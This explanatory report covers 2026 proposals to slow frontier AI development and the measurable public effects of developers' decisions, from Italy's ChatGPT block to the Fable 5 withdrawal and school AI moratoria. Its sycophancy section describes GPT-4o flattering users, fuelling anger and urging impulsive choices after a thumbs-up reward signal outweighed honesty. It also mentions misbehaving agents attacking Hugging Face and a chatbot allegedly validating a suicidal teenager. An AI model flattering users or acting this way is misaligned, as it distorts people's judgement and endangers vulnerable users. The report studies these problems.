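Drug companies also gain a great deal from reaching the market first, but they rarely compete by skipping safety tests. Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute this to a combination of regulation, liability and customer demand in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which draws on work by Amanda Askell and colleagues. A regulator must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. A company that cuts corners risks rejection, enormous lawsuits and a ruined reputation. Doctors and insurers also prefer medicines supported by good evidence.

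Drug approval matters most for the race because it binds every competitor. A company that runs a long trial doesn't lose to one that skips the trial, because a company can't sell a drug without approval. Patents also help because they can stop a rival from selling the same medicine while its inventor is still testing it. An AI developer has less protection, and its customers have more trouble judging whether a model is safe.

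AI would be harder to approve than drugs. A drug trial measures the effects of one fixed product on particular patients, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks and its developer may replace it within months. The example of drug approval is therefore a better reason to hold every developer to the same requirements than to copy the trials.

### What developers proposed in 2026

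In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the July letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's model relies on the same assumption to make delay worthwhile.

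Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, then coordinating the pace of AI development among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

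In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in November. Its main speed limit, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to help build the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gave no figures for them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

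OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Roughly speaking, a model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction.

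Perplexity would have missed much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't cover. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because they also depend on the training data and on how each model splits text into pieces. OpenAI itself suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Even an imperfect shared measure would let developers check whether their rivals were slowing down too.

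### Would slowing down do more harm than good?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. He would combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, and would also seek cooperation on safety. This is a reasonable answer for a delay of a few months, but it wouldn't justify the four-year delay in Gan's main case, which would almost certainly need China's agreement.

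Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, fears that the biggest developers would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and obeying it wouldn't protect them from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's further condition that states should be free to pass stricter laws. These terms protect small firms, but not a company about to become a serious rival. In Gan's results, adding a fourth developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, so established companies could claim that they were keeping competitors out for safety's sake.

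Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay better products may be harming their customers. Altman said in July that any slowdown must not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). By November lawyers were publishing guidance such as Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). Gan notes that American law already treats some joint work on standards more leniently, and argues for distinguishing safety rules from agreements on prices. Amodei accepts that some coordination would need the government's help. A law that set the pace directly would avoid much of the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

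Delay could also lead to deaths if AI speeds up medical research. Amodei takes this seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. He replies that progress would still seem fast and that careful development would preserve the benefits. How much delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main case, limiting the delay to one year still achieves about 40% of the full rule's reduction in risk, so most of the delay under the full rule goes toward the remaining 60%.

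Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban because he believes developers can build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build superintelligent AI first. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes this, or how Anthropic would know if he were wrong.

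The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win that many votes without weakening a bill until it does little.

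## What effects on the public can be traced to developers' decisions?

Arguments about slowing AI development mostly concern catastrophes that haven't happened. Effects that have already reached the public are hard to trace to one developer's decision, because models change often and people's lives change for many other reasons. The clearest cases are those where a model suddenly changed or disappeared on a known date.

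### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it praise and agree with people too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the update probably reached fewer because OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

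The flattery came from how OpenAI rewards models in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

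Some invented scores show how this can happen. The main signal prefers an honest answer, and the thumbs prefer a flattering one:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Users' thumbs | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if thumbs count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The answers are the same in the last two rows, but the heavier weight on thumbs trains the model to flatter.

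None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The scored tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it tested whether people liked the model and sycophantic answers tend to please users.

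By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Sycophancy later declined but didn't disappear. In the test conversations of *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o but still showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

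OpenAI has traced the change in the model to particular decisions, but its accounts don't measure how that change affected users, so evidence of those effects has to come from experiments.

### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. They then had 800 participants discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with participants whose chatbot didn't flatter them, those with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and trusted the chatbot more. Participants gave these ratings just after one conversation, so nobody knows how many went on to apologise.

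The effects over several weeks look smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either talked to an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

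Users don't always recognise flattery as the problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners solving technical problems with a chatbot, one participant suggested a mistaken theory to the less flattering version. The chatbot disagreed, and the participant judged it unreliable. A thumbs-down rating would have recorded the disagreement as a fault in the chatbot.

The strongest evidence against alarm about sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was plainly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people who used it moved away from their first leanings,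 and they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would strengthen people's leanings.

The two sets of results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. Flattering advice can be better than no advice and still worse than the same advice without the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it lost most of its useful effect. The comparison between chatbots matters more for judging a developer, because the developer decides how much its model flatters.

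It is less clear that the market rewards flattery. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 54.6% of people chose the flattering chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much flattery as current models provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

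### Italy's month without ChatGPT

When a developer withdraws a model, researchers can study what people had been getting from it. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until 28 April. Economists could then compare Italy with neighbouring countries that still had access.

Evidence on how Italy's block of ChatGPT affected programmers is contradictory. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that output in Italy fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered, but this figure covers only releases of finished software by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these programmers released something on a typical day, and the block cut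 that to about 1.2%. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one covering more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). This time they found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine jobs such as fixing bugs. The economists' explanation for the beginners' improvement is that ChatGPT had made coding mistakes they couldn't spot.

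In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and estimated that the block lowered output by 6.4%, with the largest drop among beginners. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages.

The length of the studies may explain part of the conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four working days on either side of the block, and a beginner who stops asking a chatbot for help might finish small tasks faster that week but get stuck on harder ones later. Still, 6.4% is a large average drop for a group that includes people who never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using it, their output would have had to fall by about 19%. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available during the block, and many Italians got round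 the block with software that hides a user's location.

The stock market's reaction seems too large to reflect lost work. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated that shares in the Italian firms whose work AI could most affect fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms. The Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly. A firm worth 15 years of profits would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it lost an entire month's profit. Investors may instead have feared lasting restrictions, which would be consistent with the exposed shares not noticeably recovering in the two months after ChatGPT came back. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block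 than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

These studies date from the first months of GPT-4, so they are not a guide to what people would lose now in a month without AI.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, too little time to separate foreign users from American ones. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns that firms whose software automatically switched to the latest version could be using Fable 5 without having chosen it. Access returned on 1 July.

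Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order shut it down, and Anthropic's other models kept working. That makes it hard to believe the claim by the head of an Indian security firm, quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, that the order had revoked a technology "hundreds of millions already used". *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports a narrower and more plausible complaint from about 100 security specialists, who wanted to use the model to find flaws before attackers did.

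At least one study has measured how losing a better model affected programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared people who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a control group. It found no sign that losing the model lowered the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that a project accepts, or that upgrades to new models, which interrupted nobody, raised it.

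The study is useful evidence against the idea that each new release transforms its users' work, but it misses some of what customers may have lost. It leaves out the first weekend, when any scramble to switch models would have been worst. Its merge rate also doesn't show how difficult the work was. Many Fable 5 users moved to the older Opus 4.8, which could have slowed that model down for everyone. If people in the control group were using it, their work would have suffered too, and the comparison would understate the loss.

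### Children and companion chatbots

OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy partly by adding an age check to keep out children under 13. In most other places, chatbots relied on users to state their own age. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, allowed Americans to join from the age of 13. In a 2025 survey cited by *Living with AI Companions* (2026), more than half of American teenagers reported using AI companions at least a few times a month.

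In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They blamed his death on design choices, including ChatGPT's memory and its tendency to validate whatever he told it. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o in 2024 to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help.

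OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

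The timing suggests that the lawsuits and the publicity around them drove these changes. The chatbots' effect on the two boys is much harder to establish. Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided the question in her case.

Research on ordinary users of companion chatbots can't settle the question either. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But these people chose to use a chatbot, and some may have done so because their friendships were already failing. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also didn't answer the second survey.

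### Why two school districts said no

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade, which most finish at 13 or 14. The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school enrolment. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). Los Angeles is blocking generative AI on student devices in all grades while it writes a policy.

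Taitt's *No AI until high school* reports that parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium in New York, and that more than half the City Council had signed a letter asking the city to stop expanding AI in classrooms. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need teachers and human connection, and accused the technology industry of presenting AI in early education as inevitable. Part of this opposition is a reaction to screens in general. The same policy limits time on ordinary devices, and Los Angeles had already taken school-issued devices away from its youngest pupils in June.

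Developers' habit of adding AI to products that customers already have also affects the public. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* reports that more than 38 programs the city had allowed will lose their AI features unless they meet its new standards. If a developer adds a chatbot to a reading program that a school has already approved, pupils may get the chatbot without the school having decided to give them one.

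The design of a tool can change what pupils learn from it. In a 2024 experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice. Those students solved 48% more practice problems than students without it, but then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This supports restricting general chatbots more than removing every AI tutor.

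New York plans to spend the year studying AI's effects and will allow supervised trials of five AI programs for up to 50,000 high-school students. If it chose the classes at random, it could compare them with similar classes that didn't take part. Comparing eighth-graders with ninth-graders would reveal little, because most ninth-graders won't have AI in class either, and students of any age can use a chatbot at home.

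### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, which processes payroll for millions of Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used these records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in this group fell by 6%, while it rose among older workers in the same occupations. After controlling for anything that affected a whole firm, the economists found a 13% relative decline for young workers. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

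Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger reached a similar result in 2025 from the job histories of workers at 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than those that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024, found practically no effect on pay or hours in 11 occupations exposed to generative AI. Denmark may differ from America, and an average over workers of all ages can obscure losses among the youngest.

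The American decline also has other possible explanations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as interest rates were rising and technology firms were ending a hiring spree. Comparing workers within one firm removes the effect of shocks that hit all its staff equally, but a firm that is short of money may cut beginners first whether or not AI can do their work. Still, the losses are concentrated in jobs that AI can take over, which suggests that AI is a cause. These data all end before the agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks without help.

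Even if AI caused the whole decline, that would be an effect of AI's arrival, not of how developers chose to test or release it. To isolate the effect of a developer's decision, economists would need to compare two similar groups of employers, one of which got a model months later than the other. Neither the Italian block nor the 19 days without Fable 5 lasted long enough to show up in hiring. Faster releases probably leave workers and colleges less time to adjust, but these studies don't test that.

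### Does one company's failure damage trust in the rest?

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested whether people blame AI in general when one system fails. They told some participants that an algorithm had made a mistake in a public service, such as handling benefits in one American state, and told others that a person had made it. Those who read about the algorithm's mistake became more doubtful of a different algorithm elsewhere, while those who read about the person's mistake were less inclined to doubt another official. A careful hospital or tax office could therefore lose some public trust because of mistakes by a chatbot it has never used.

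The effect is harder to see outside the laboratory. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. In June 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, it was 50%, almost the same as the year before. But most respondents had probably never heard of the update, and a yearly poll would miss a brief loss of trust. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, which drew far more attention, happened after this poll.

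Such stories may also affect how people see AI elsewhere, including in New York's schools. Michael Mulgrew, who heads the city's teachers' union, said parents were getting very upset because "all they hear are these horror stories about A.I." The moratorium that followed covers reading and maths programs as well as the chatbots in those stories.
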